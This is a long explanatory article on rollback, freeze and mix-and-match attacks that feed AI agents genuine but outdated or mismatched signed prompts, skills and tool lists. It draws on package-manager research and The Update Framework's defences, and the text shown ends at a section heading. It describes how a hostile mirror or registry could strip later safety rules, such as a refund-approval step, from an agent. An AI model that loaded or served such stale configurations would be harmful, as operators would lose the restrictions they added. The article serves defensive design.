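# Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks on AI agent configurations and skill files

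## What an agent loads, and what signing and pinning prove

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, querying a database or sending a message. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness. The harness supplies the model's tools, manages the text that the model sees and runs the loop that chains one action to the next. The agent's behavior depends heavily on the files that the harness loads, which together form the agent configuration: a system prompt, instruction files, tool definitions, skills and the model's weights.

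Publishers can sign these files, as software companies sign programs, and users can pin the versions they have reviewed. Neither step proves that a file is current or that it belongs with the other files in use. Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks exploit this gap by delivering genuine, properly signed files that are out of date or do not belong together.

### The parts of an agent configuration

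Model weights are the numbers, often many billions, produced by a developer's training run. Some developers keep them on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for download. The program that runs the model reads the weights into memory when it starts. The agent's other parts reach the model later, mostly as text.

The system prompt comes before anything the user types. The company behind the product usually writes it and inserts it on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic updates it periodically. The updates do not apply to the Claude API, where developers write their own prompts. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Outsiders cannot look up the versions used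 in other chats.

A coding agent also reads instruction files from the project it is working on. The common format is AGENTS.md, which is plain Markdown with no required fields. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to the format's own site. The project's developers write the file, and it arrives with the code. It typically covers where relevant code lives, which commands to run, which files need special handling, and what must be true before a change counts as complete (Kearns, 2026, *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*). A large project may have one such file per subproject, and the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence. OpenAI's main repository has had 88. Agents load AGENTS.md and its counterpart CLAUDE.md at startup and follow them in session after session (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). A census cited in *Does the Agent's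 Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

Tool definitions often come from another machine. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, the agent's client requests a list of tools from a server, and the server's developer writes the definitions. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 specification, a definition has a name, a description and an input schema, plus optional fields such as icons and annotations. No field holds a version number or a signature. The list may change, and a server can notify clients when it does. Under Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), a client may cache the list for as long as the server permits instead of requesting it again for every task.

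A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference files. Anyone can write one. A registry is a service or list where users find and download skills, and a loader is a program that fetches, checks and installs them. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description. An author may add a version number in a free-form metadata field, but there is no field for a signature. Anthropic explains in an engineering post that the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup. It reads the body of SKILL.md when it selects the skill as relevant to a task, and opens the scripts and reference files only if it needs them. Li and colleagues note that when the agent runs a script, the model receives only the output, never the source code.

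### Digest, signature and pin

The first version of a hypothetical skill, refund-helper, instructs an agent to issue whatever refund a customer requests. After an expensive mistake, the publisher releases version 2, which adds a line instructing the agent to use the request_approval tool before refunding more than $100. In the same release, the publisher adds the tool's definition to its tool list.

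A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The common SHA-256 function produces a digest of 64 characters. Suppose the digest of version 1 begins 4c1e and that of version 2 begins 9b07. Changing a single comma in either file would change its digest, so a client that already has the right digest can tell whether it received the right bytes. But a digest doesn't prove where it came from, and someone who can replace the file on a download page can usually replace the digest printed next to it.

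A signature solves that problem. The publisher signs with a private key, and any client with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved exactly these bytes. In the example, the publisher signed version 1 in good faith and later signed version 2. Both signatures are valid, because releasing version 2 does not invalidate the signature on version 1.

A pin is the client's own record of the exact version or digest it will accept. A client that has pinned version 2's digest, 9b07, will refuse version 1 no matter who signed it, which makes a digest pin the strongest of these checks on what gets installed. Pinning a version number is weaker because whoever runs the registry decides which bytes are served under that number. A pin also blocks legitimate updates. If the publisher finds another fault and releases version 3, the pinned client stays on version 2 even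 without an attacker, and whoever moves the pin has to learn from somewhere which version to choose.

Pinning a skill also doesn't pin the code that the skill downloads while it runs. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* notes that if a script has unpinned dependencies, a reviewer can read every file in the folder and still not know what will execute next month. SafeDep recommends pinning the dependencies as well.

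NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes, but its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe"; it proves that the released skill is the one NVIDIA signed. The signature covers the whole folder, and NVIDIA adds it after scanning and review, so a valid signature is some evidence that people looked at the contents. But they looked on a particular date, and version 1 of refund-helper would have passed its review because nobody had yet seen the mistake.

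User approvals have a similar but looser weakness. Li and colleagues observe that when a user approves a skill, the trust attaches to the skill's identity, not to a fixed version of its content. They worry about a later change for the worse, known as a rug pull. An earlier version that returns under the same name inherits the approval just as easily.

### Older, newer, together

Checking a file's signature does not establish whether the file is older than the one the client already had, whether a newer version exists, or whether a set of files belongs together. An attacker can exploit each of these gaps.

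In a rollback attack, the attacker gets a client to accept a validly signed version older than one it has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same old, validly signed responses so that the client does not detect an update. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker serves a combination of validly signed files that were never current at the same time.

In all three attacks on refund-helper, every file passes its signature check. In a rollback, a client that has version 2 receives version 1 and installs it. In a freeze, a client still on version 1 asks for updates every night and gets the same signed answer, that version 1 is the latest. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker delivers the new skill with the old tool list. The skill then directs the agent to a request_approval tool that does not exist for this client, and how the agent handles a large refund is unpredictable.

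The names rollback, freeze and mix-and-match come from work on ordinary software updates. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing files securely even when mirrors are hostile or some keys are stolen, lists all three among the attacks it must defeat. It defines rollback relative to what the client previously *knew to be available*, so a client that had heard of version 2 without installing it should be protected too. The project's overview page, The Update Framework's *Security*, extends integrity from single files to a client's whole view of a repository. If a trusted party provides two files, the client should see the latest version of both. The page's account of freshness requires the client to refuse old files and to recognise when it may be having trouble getting updates.

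This also applies to files that aren't programs. TUF treats the files it distributes as opaque, and its specification lists single text files as one possibility, which would include a prompt or a SKILL.md.

### Why old text matters

Old code is dangerous because it has known vulnerabilities, but an attacker must still find a way to exploit one. An agent that reads last month's prompt simply follows last month's rules, which may lack restrictions that somebody added after a failure. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) likens system prompts to warning signs that hint at a past accident, and reads them as lists of what the model did before its makers told it to stop.

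Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that the 5.1 prompt has a long new section against reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books. Anthropic added it within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. The Fable 5 prompt is just as genuine but lacks the section, so a client rolled back to it would lose those restrictions. The client would also regain some rules that Fable 5.1 dropped, including several meant to keep users from growing dependent on Claude.

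The restriction may also exist because of a fault in the weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. OpenAI's models had developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and the company traced it to a reward it had used to train one of ChatGPT's personalities. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins. The fault is still in the weights, so using them with a prompt from before the repair would bring the goblins back. If the habit had been dangerous, the instruction would have been an important safeguard.

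Sometimes new weights make a line in the prompt unnecessary. Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3.7 had a step-by-step procedure for counting letters, which the Claude 4 prompt omits. Willison asked the newer model how many Rs are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly without the procedure.

Wang and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 2,608 revised skills and found that 55% of the revisions added or deleted a rule or procedure. To measure the effect on agents, they built 80 sandbox tasks, each requiring a rule that a maintainer had actually added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of the tasks with the old skill text and in 81% with the new. For Devstral Small, an open model made for coding agents, the figures were 44% and 80%. In tests on single answers, older and newer generations of the same model family gained about equally from an added rule, so there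 is little reason to think better models have made the wording irrelevant.

These are large effects, but they concern rules that name a command, a path or an identifier, and the researchers' selection under-represented permission guardrails. The study is good evidence that agents given an old file follow its old instructions. It doesn't establish how often they would also lose a safety limit, which may be rare for many files. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, found security requirements in only 14.8% of them. Rolling back an average instruction file would therefore be more likely to remove a build command than a guardrail. When a file does contain a guardrail, rollback tends to remove it, because developers add to these files in frequent small steps and rarely delete anything. An older version is mostly the current one with lines missing.

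### The attacker

In all three attacks, the attacker controls what the client receives. The Update Framework describes an attacker who can respond to a client's requests, either by intercepting traffic or by compromising a mirror, a server that holds copies of the publisher's files. An attacker who controls a skill registry can do the same to an agent. The attacker does not have the publisher's signing key and cannot forge its signature. Li and colleagues set similar limits in their threat model for skills, where the attacker cannot break cryptography, alter the model or its training data, or use any privileged access to the user's machine beyond what an installed skill obtains. An attacker who has stolen the signing key can do much more and is a separate case.

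An attacker without the publisher's signing key has to reuse what the publisher has already released. Old releases are plentiful. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the revision histories of 3,159 skills from public repositories and found a median gap of under three days between consecutive versions. Li and colleagues note that copies persist in other repositories and on users' machines, so taking a skill down does not help much. The publisher's signature on an old release also remains valid. Attackers need old releases only when skills are signed, because without signatures they can serve any text.

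Someone in this position can also refuse to answer. No update framework can prevent that, and the TUF specification requires only that the framework detect when a client is unable to update.

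## Attacks on signed Linux packages and the framework built in reply

Linux distributions faced this problem long before anyone built AI agents. A distribution such as Debian or Fedora delivers its software in packages, which a program called a package manager downloads and installs along with any other packages they depend on. The package manager has full control of the machine, so anyone who can fool it can take over the machine. *Package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) reports that until 2008, people considered most popular package managers completely secure because they checked signatures.

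In *A Look In the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues examined ten package managers: the eight most popular on Linux, one for BSD systems, and their own research system, Stork. All ten had vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit without breaking or stealing a key.

The attacker in the study controls what the client receives, has copies of old packages and metadata from neglected mirrors, and can exploit flaws in some of the old versions. But the attacker knows of no flaw in any current version and can't predict which package a client will request. If a client accepted only current files, this attacker could do little more than interrupt downloads or flood the machine with data.

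### What the publisher signs

A Linux repository has three layers. The packages are the bottom layer. The package metadata above them gives each package's version, dependencies and digest. The root metadata, a small file at the top, lists the digests of the package metadata files. A publisher can sign any of these layers, and Cappos and colleagues found that the choice largely determined what an attacker could do.

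Pacman, ports and Slaktool checked no signatures, so a hostile mirror could send its own software. YUM and urpmi checked the signature on each package but not the metadata, so an attacker could not forge a package but could offer any mix of old signed ones. Neither program compared the downloaded metadata with the copy inside the signed package, so the attacker could also falsely list a vulnerable package as a dependency of every other package. The client would then install the vulnerable package along with whatever the user had requested.

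Portage and Stork checked signatures on package metadata, which prevented attackers from adding false dependencies. But Portage's developers signed a separate metadata file for each package, so an attacker could still combine versions from different months. Stork used one signed, timestamped file for all packages, and was the only one of the ten package managers to refuse any file older than the last one it had accepted.

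APT, APT-RPM and YaST checked a signature on the root metadata, whose digests cover the whole repository. An attacker therefore had to reproduce the repository exactly as it stood on one past date, and could not serve vulnerable versions of two packages that had been vulnerable at different times. But none of the three programs compared timestamps, although all had one available, so a client that had received last week's metadata yesterday would accept year-old metadata today. The 2008 paper calls this a replay attack, the forerunner of what TUF calls rollback.

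All ten package managers were open to freeze attacks. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*, a public summary of the research, gives the example of a Debian release of OpenSSL, an encryption library, with a known security flaw. The package list from before the fix still has a valid signature, so a mirror can keep a client on the flawed version indefinitely by continuing to send that list.

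A signature on one skill folder, like NVIDIA's, works at the same level as the package signatures that YUM checked. Signing only the root metadata has a different drawback, because someone who receives a single package by hand has no practical way to check it. The same would be true of a skill folder sent by a colleague. Cappos and colleagues therefore recommended signing the root metadata and also either the packages or their metadata. When they tried this in Stork, the overhead was 2–5%.

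### Running a hostile mirror

Most distributions relied on outside organizations to host their mirrors. To see how hard it would be for an attacker to host one, the researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a fictitious administrator, and leased a server for $200 a month. They applied to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu, and all five added the server to their official lists. Samuel and Cappos report that none of the five required more than an email. Thousands of machines, including military and government computers, then requested updates from it. The researchers sent them only genuine files and tested the attacks on their own systems.

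Some distributions checked that mirrors were up to date, but a hostile mirror could recognize the checking server and send it current files while sending old ones to everyone else. Fedora also let a mirror's administrator claim a range of internet addresses to serve, so an attacker could have targeted one organization's machines.

To estimate the damage, Cappos and colleagues took 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and assumed that an attacker could exploit 25 randomly chosen old package versions. If the package manager let the attacker mix versions from different dates, about 900 clients would have installed a vulnerable one. If the attacker had to use versions from a single past date, the number fell below 500. With no signatures, or with YUM's, about four times as many clients would have been compromised as in the mixing case. None would have been compromised with a package manager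 that checked signed root metadata and also blocked replay and freeze attacks. Overall, the researchers estimated that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise 150 to 1,500 clients a week. Including machines that the mirror could crash with an endless download, they estimated that it could affect hundreds to thousands of clients a week.

The estimates for package managers with signed metadata are upper bounds. Most package managers refuse to replace an installed package with an older one, so a replay works only on a client installing that package for the first time. The request log did not distinguish these clients from those that already had the package. The estimates also ignore the distributions' own safeguards.

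openSUSE (2008) objected on both points within a week of the public summary. YaST would not downgrade a package automatically, and openSUSE served all metadata from its own server, leaving only the packages to the mirrors. Cappos and colleagues agree that the central server gave significant protection against hostile mirrors. It did not protect against someone intercepting the connection, and here openSUSE fell back on the rule against downgrades. But a freeze attack involves no downgrade, and a user installing a package for the first time has nothing to downgrade from. By early 2009, according to Samuel and Cappos, openSUSE's developers were promising protection against both replay and freeze attacks in their next release.

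Debian and Ubuntu served security updates from an official server, but this safeguard could fail without anyone noticing. If the server was down, clients used whatever the mirrors offered. Some popular tools for finding a faster mirror removed the security server from the client's settings.

### Content, timeliness and repository state

Samuel and Cappos then worked with Nick Mathewson and Roger Dingledine of the Tor Project, which makes anonymity software and had written its own secure updater, Thandy. Their 2010 paper, *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, divides what an updater must authenticate into content, timeliness and repository state.

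If an updater doesn't authenticate the content of an update, an attacker can supply malicious software. If it doesn't authenticate timeliness, the attacker can mount a freeze attack. If it doesn't authenticate repository state (the set of files available at a given moment), the attacker can mount a mix-and-match attack, which the paper calls a metadata inconsistency attack. The paper doesn't list rollback separately, but rollback fits best under timeliness, since Samuel and Cappos had already described replay and freeze as the same attack from a cryptanalyst's point of view.

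A signature on a file protects only the file's content. In the 2010 survey of updaters, YUM on CentOS had only this protection. APT on Ubuntu also protected repository state, but not timeliness. Firefox's and Google's updaters relied on a secure connection to the publisher's server for timeliness, and no updater in the survey used signed files to show that its information was recent. The library managers for Perl, Python, PHP and Ruby authenticated nothing.

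A secure connection depends on a private key held on a public-facing server, where it is relatively easy to steal. Signing keys were also at risk. In August 2008, intruders broke into Fedora's package-signing server. At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed that the key had not leaked, but had no secure way to make clients stop trusting the signed packages. Samuel and colleagues therefore designed TUF for a stronger attacker than the one in the 2008 study, one who can answer clients' requests and has also stolen at least one key.

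### Four roles

TUF divides the publisher's authority among four roles. A role is a set of keys that clients trust for one job, and each role signs its own metadata file. The 2010 paper calls the snapshot role "release".

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | What someone who stole only this role's keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for each role | Offline | Everything, including installing malicious files |
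| Targets | The names, sizes and digests of the files that clients want | Offline | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all targets metadata | Offline where practical | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The version and digest of the current snapshot | Online | Freeze clients until other metadata expires |

TUF's root metadata lists keys, unlike the root metadata in a Linux repository, which ties the repository together. In TUF, the snapshot and timestamp files do that.

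The roles are separate because their keys face different risks. Clients need frequent proof that their information is recent, so a program must sign new timestamp files automatically, with a key on a connected machine. Since that key is the most likely to be stolen, its role has the least power. The root keys have the most power, but the publisher uses them so rarely that they can stay on a disconnected machine or in special hardware. If another role's key is stolen, the publisher uses the root keys to sign a new list of keys without it.

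The Update Framework's specification recommends keeping the snapshot key offline, whereas The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows it online so that a busy repository can release updates continuously. The risk is that someone who steals both the timestamp and snapshot keys can mount mix-and-match attacks, though they would still need the targets keys to supply malicious files.

Each role also has a threshold, the number of its keys that must sign before a client accepts the metadata. If the threshold is two of three keys, a thief with one key can't sign anything that clients will accept. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds above one for the root and targets roles, but consider a single key sufficient for timestamp and usually for snapshot. A role's keys must be on separate systems with different passwords, because several keys stored together are little safer than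 one.

NIST's *CVE-2026-23992 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in go-tuf, an implementation of TUF in the Go programming language, that allowed a compromised or badly configured repository to set the signature threshold to zero. The client then accepted metadata without verifying any signature. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.3.1.

The targets role can also delegate trust for some of the files to another set of keys. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI, the main public repository of Python libraries, in which each of more than 8,000 libraries had its own delegated role. A developer could sign new versions of only their own library. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, which was close to what Python's installer already downloaded on each run. A skill registry with thousands of independent authors could use the same arrangement.

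### Adoption

Work on TUF began in late 2009. According to the timeline in The Update Framework's *News*, the software company Docker built it into its image-signing system in 2015, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, took it on in 2017. Uptane is a variant for cars. Sigstore, a software-signing project, has used TUF to manage its root keys since 2021. *signing is for the bad days* (2026) notes that Santiago Torres-Arias, one of Sigstore's creators, had worked on TUF under Cappos.

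PyPI has moved much more slowly. The Python community accepted a plan for TUF in February 2020 and held a ceremony to generate the keys that October. In 2024, the summary of the EuroPython talk *It's happening* said the plan was still not in production. The talk presented a tool meant to spare repository maintainers the details of running TUF, which suggests that the work involved was part of the obstacle. Signing also has no visible benefit until something goes wrong, as *signing is for the bad days* points out, and this probably slowed adoption too.

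### What TUF leaves to others

When an attacker blocks all updates, TUF can only report the failure. The program using TUF has to handle it, perhaps by showing a warning or emailing an administrator. An agent's operator would have to decide whether the agent should keep working from the prompt it already has or stop.

TUF also doesn't check whether a file's instructions are appropriate. If an authorized employee signs a prompt that permits unlimited refunds, TUF will deliver it to every agent like any other file. Samuel and colleagues assume that the publisher's internal processes are secure and leave them out of scope. Installation is out of scope too. TUF's role ends when it hands over the verified files, so it doesn't prevent an agent from later loading an old copy from somewhere else on the disk.

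The client must also start with genuine root metadata, which normally comes with the updater. An attacker who replaced that copy could choose all the keys the client trusts.

TUF's guarantees apply to one repository at a time. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a paper on AI package registries, notes that TUF provides no way to prove which of several registries distributed a file. A client can use several TUF repositories, but the specification says the application must decide how to interpret identical or differing files from them. An agent may get its prompt from one company, its skills from a public registry and its tool definitions from someone else's server. Even if all three used TUF, no snapshot would cover the combination.

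### An agent release under TUF

Suppose a company publishes all its agent's files through a single TUF repository. The current release consists of version 12 of the system prompt, version 7 of the tool manifest (the list of tool definitions) and version 4 of the refund skill. A different team maintains each file, and the targets role has delegated trust for that file to the team's keys.

TUF's snapshot lists the versions of metadata files, not of the prompts and skills themselves, so each of the company's teams gives its metadata the same version number as the release it describes. When the prompt team released prompt 12, for example, it signed version 12 of its metadata, which contains the new prompt's digest. Snapshot 31 lists the prompt metadata at version 12, the manifest metadata at 7 and the skill metadata at 4, along with the top-level targets file that names the three teams' keys.

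A server signs a new timestamp file several times a day. Each file lists snapshot 31 as current and expires after 24 hours, the expiry period TUF's developers suggest.

When a client checks for updates, it looks for new root metadata and then downloads the timestamp file. If the timestamp identifies a snapshot that the client doesn't have, the client downloads the snapshot and then the targets metadata, including the three teams' metadata. It gets the digests of the prompt, the manifest and the skill from the targets metadata. At each step it checks signatures, versions and expiry dates, and it releases the three files to the agent only if they match their digests.

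The client then stores the verified metadata as its trusted state and compares it with whatever it receives next. An attacker on the network may also have stored prompt 11, manifest 6, skill 3, snapshot 30 and yesterday's timestamp, all with valid signatures.

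## Rollback: serving an older approved version

A signature does not expire on its own. A client verifies it by running a calculation on the file's bytes, the signature and the publisher's public key, and the same inputs always give the same result. If prompt 11 passes today, it will still pass in ten years. The publisher can tell clients to stop trusting the key, but then every good file that depends on that key fails too. The publisher can also put an expiry date in the signed file, but this helps only if the client checks the date against a reliable clock.

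An attacker can't change the version number inside a signed file without breaking the signature, so version 11 of a prompt always arrives labelled as 11. But a client can't tell from the label alone whether 11 is the newest version or one that the publisher replaced a year ago. It needs a version number recorded earlier for comparison.

In TUF, that number comes from the client's trusted state, which the client must keep in permanent storage. For example, tough, a TUF client library from Amazon Web Services (AWS), needs a directory on a persistent disk. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, it stores the latest timestamp, snapshot and targets metadata there "to detect version rollback attacks".

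Small internet-connected devices need the same protection. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, require each update's manifest to have a sequence number that only increases. A device must reject any manifest with a lower number than one it already holds, and the number must never wrap to zero. Publishers may use the date and time as the number so they don't have to coordinate a counter, but devices must treat it only as a counter.

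### The version checks in order

A TUF client starts with the root metadata. If it trusts root version 3, it will accept only version 4 next. A threshold of the root keys listed in version 3 and a threshold of those listed in version 4 must both have signed the new file. The client then looks for version 5, and continues until the repository has no newer version. A client that was switched off during several key changes can therefore follow them one by one, if the publisher keeps every root version available. An attacker can't send the client back to root version 2, which might list a key that someone has since stolen.

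The client next checks the timestamp file's version number. If it is lower than the stored copy's, the client discards the new file and reports a possible rollback. If the numbers are equal, nothing has changed and the client stops without an error. If the number is higher, the client also checks that the snapshot version listed in the new file is not lower than the one listed in the stored copy.

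The new snapshot must match the version and digest in the timestamp file. The client then checks that every targets metadata file listed in the stored snapshot also appears in the new one, with the same or a higher version number. If an entry could disappear, the client would lose its record of that file's version, and a later snapshot could list the file again with any version number.

Finally, the targets metadata must have exactly the version that the snapshot lists. All these version numbers belong to metadata files, so the client relies on the publisher to raise them with each release, as The Update Framework's release procedure does for the targets, snapshot and timestamp files. If a team changed a prompt but left its metadata at version 12, the version comparison would treat the old and new metadata as equally recent.

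### Snapshot 31 and snapshot 29

In the example from the previous section, the client trusts snapshot 31, which lists the prompt metadata at version 12. Suppose its stored timestamp file is number 412. An attacker who controls a mirror wants the agent to use an older prompt, and has kept snapshot 29 and timestamp 397, which lists that snapshot. Because 397 is lower than 412, the client stops before requesting the snapshot. The attacker could instead wait for the company's next release, pass on the genuine new timestamp file and substitute snapshot 29 for the new snapshot. The client would reject snapshot 29 because its digest would not match the one in the new timestamp file.

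An attacker who has stolen only the timestamp key can sign a timestamp 413 that lists snapshot 29. This file passes the check on the timestamp's own version number, which has risen, but the client still rejects it because the snapshot number it lists has fallen from 31 to 29.

If the attacker also has the snapshot key, they can sign a new snapshot 32 that lists the prompt metadata at version 11. The timestamp and snapshot numbers have both risen, but the client also compares the entries and refuses the snapshot because the prompt metadata has gone from version 12 to 11. It would also refuse a snapshot that left the prompt metadata out. To pass off the old prompt as a new release, the attacker would need the prompt team's own key, which should be offline.

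### A client with nothing stored

A newly installed client has no stored snapshot to compare against, so it can't tell that snapshot 29 has been replaced by snapshot 31. Only the root metadata shipped with the client and the expiry dates in the other files protect it from rollback.

The root metadata limits the client to files signed with trusted keys. An out-of-date copy in the installer still works, because the client can update it one version at a time until it reaches the latest. Expiry dates limit how old the files can be. In the example, timestamp files last 24 hours, so the one that listed snapshot 29 expired long ago. The attacker can use only a timestamp file that has not yet expired, which is at most a day old. Without expiry dates, the attacker could give a new client any release that the company had ever signed with its current keys.

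A client that has been offline for a long time is only slightly better off. Moran and colleagues describe an attacker who sends it a version newer than the installed one but older than the latest. A client that last saw prompt 8 would likewise accept an outdated prompt 11 because its number is higher. Moran and colleagues recommend expiry dates for this case too, or showing the date to the user and asking for confirmation. They suggest checking with a trusted time server instead if the user is the attacker.

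The deployment guidance for Uptane, the variant of TUF for cars, calls for putting current metadata on each of a car's computers before the car leaves the factory, so that each computer can verify the first files it receives. Each computer must also get a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on or resets. Otherwise an attacker could pass off expired metadata as current.

An agent may go through a first installation many times a day, because operators often run agents in containers, isolated environments that start from a fixed image and disappear when the task is done. Each run starts with the versions recorded in the image, or with none, unless the operator keeps the trusted state in permanent storage outside the container. Rebuilding the image often with fresh metadata also helps, but less reliably.

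### Files that the client has never installed

A client might record versions only for the files it has installed. This is simple and uses few resources, but it leaves out files the user might install later. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) examined this gap in community repositories such as PyPI, where developers can publish software without waiting for an administrator's approval. The attacker in the study controls the repository and the keys stored on it, but not the developers' own keys.

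Like the Linux package managers, such a client can detect a rollback only for libraries the user already has. For the repository's tens of thousands of other projects, it has no earlier version number to compare against, so it accepts a genuine but vulnerable old version. Someone who has installed five skills from a registry of thousands has the same problem when they add a sixth.

TUF already protected against rollback, but clients had to download every project's metadata file to learn its version number. This was because TUF's snapshot listed each file's digest, which identifies a file but doesn't show whether it is older or newer than another.

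Mercury puts the version numbers directly in the snapshot. The client downloads the changes to this list, checks that no number has fallen, and then fetches the full metadata only for the project the user wants. The repository signs the list with an online key. If an attacker steals the key and lowers a number, clients still detect the change because they compare the new list with their stored copy.

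To measure the bandwidth overhead, Kuppusamy and colleagues used a month of PyPI's download records from spring 2014, with about 70 million requests from 1.2 million users. They simulated a new metadata release each time a developer created or updated a project, which happened 10,980 times. The table shows how much metadata one user would have downloaded under each design, with percentages relative to the average downloaded package (660 KB).

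| Design | First visit | Return after a month | Return after the repository recovers from a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed project metadata, with no protection for projects not yet installed | 0.6 KB (0.1%) | 0.02 KB (0.003%) | No recovery procedure |
| Mercury | 319 KB (48%) | 23 KB (3.5%) | 320 KB (48%) |
| Mercury with digests added | 2.4 MB (360%) | 156 KB (24%) | 2.4 MB (361%) |
| TUF with a small signed version file for each project | 7.6 MB (1,152%) | 1.1 MB (171%) | 2.3 MB (350%) |
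| TUF before Mercury | 20 MB (3,092%) | 2.1 MB (320%) | 2.3 MB (350%) |

Mercury's monthly bandwidth use was about 3.5% of the size of an average package, whereas the paper puts the earlier methods at two to three times the size of a package. TUF adopted the design, and its specification now requires version numbers in the snapshot and makes digests optional.

Without the digests, an attacker who controls a mirror and has stolen a developer's key can replace that developer's metadata with a malicious file that has the same version number, and the client won't detect the change. Adding the digests prevents this but multiplies the overhead by about seven.

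In a skill registry, the list would be larger relative to the downloads, because many skills are a few kilobytes of text and the list could easily be larger than the skill. But 23 KB a month is very little data for a program that calls a language model all day. The initial download grows in proportion to the number of projects. The researchers estimated that it would exceed the size of an average PyPI package once the repository had about 256,000 projects, roughly four times as many as it had then.

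Mercury only blocks versions older than those on the client's last saved list. If the client saved that list a month ago, an attacker who controls the repository can give it any version published since then. Kuppusamy and colleagues suggested that administrators also sign a copy of the list with offline keys, perhaps every month, so that clients would have a more recent minimum for each version number. The software companies Docker and Flynn used Mercury but left this feature out because managing another set of offline keys seemed like too much work, and because clients would wrongly detect an attack if an administrator forgot to sign on time.

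### Version numbers pushed too high

The rule that version numbers may only rise also lets attackers block updates. In a fast-forward attack, someone who has taken over the repository raises the version numbers far beyond their real values. In the example, the attacker uses stolen timestamp and snapshot keys to sign a snapshot 32 that lists the prompt metadata at version 9,000,000. The client stores the snapshot because the number has risen. It then downloads the real prompt metadata, finds version 12 instead of 9,000,000, and refuses it. The agent doesn't receive a harmful prompt, but it stops receiving prompt updates.

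Kuppusamy and colleagues consider this much less serious than a rollback, because an attacker who controls the repository could block updates more easily by serving nothing. But that blockage ends when the company regains control of its server, while the false number remains on every client that stored it. When the company releases prompt 13, those clients compare 13 with 9,000,000 and report a rollback.

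To recover, the company restores its files from an offline backup and uses the root keys to sign new root metadata that lists different timestamp and snapshot keys. When a client sees that either of these keys has changed, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the false version number. The client then accepts the next snapshot with its real version numbers.

Deleting the record doesn't let an attacker replay snapshot 29 or any other snapshot from before the change, because the client no longer trusts the old keys. The client takes its new minimum numbers from a snapshot that the company signed after the recovery.

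Replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys is also the safe way to remove entries from the snapshot. Docker and Flynn decided to keep deleted projects in their snapshots permanently because removing them would let an attacker reset the projects' version numbers. Uptane requires a carmaker that drops a supplier to keep the supplier's entry in the snapshot unless the carmaker replaces both keys.

### Mistakes in client software

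These checks are simple comparisons, yet programmers have repeatedly got them wrong. In 2022, NVD's *CVE-2022-29173 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described a flaw in go-tuf, the Go implementation of TUF. For every role except root, the client ignored its stored metadata and compared new version numbers with the default value of zero. Any real version number is greater than zero, so the check always passed, and a client that trusted snapshot 31 would have accepted snapshot 29.

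The same release of go-tuf also saved timestamp and snapshot files as trusted before it had finished checking the versions they referred to. The developers fixed both problems in version 0.3.0, and upgrading was the only remedy.

AWS's tough library had similar faults. According to AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025), it did not properly check the version of new root metadata, and it failed to detect some rollbacks when the repository used delegated roles. The second fault would matter to the company in the example, where each file's metadata belongs to a delegated team.

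Another fault was that when tough detected a rollback in a timestamp file, it correctly rejected the file but stored it anyway. According to the advisory, as reproduced by the security company Kodem, the client might then mistake valid timestamp files for rollbacks and refuse genuine updates. The TUF-Conformance project, which tests whether clients follow the specification, found the faults, and AWS fixed them in version 0.20.0.

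A year later, AWS had to fix the tough library again, in version 0.22.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-6967* (2026) reports that the library did not enforce expiry dates, digests or file lengths for delegated metadata, so someone with a delegated key could put bad metadata in a client's store.

Even a programmer who follows the specification closely can miss a case. A blog post by VMware describes a test in which the client's stored timestamp file has expired. The client must still use the file in the rollback check, because its version number is a valid minimum even though the file no longer shows what is current. Anyone building a skill loader would do better to use a maintained TUF client that passes the conformance tests than to reimplement these comparisons.

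### Withdrawing a bad release

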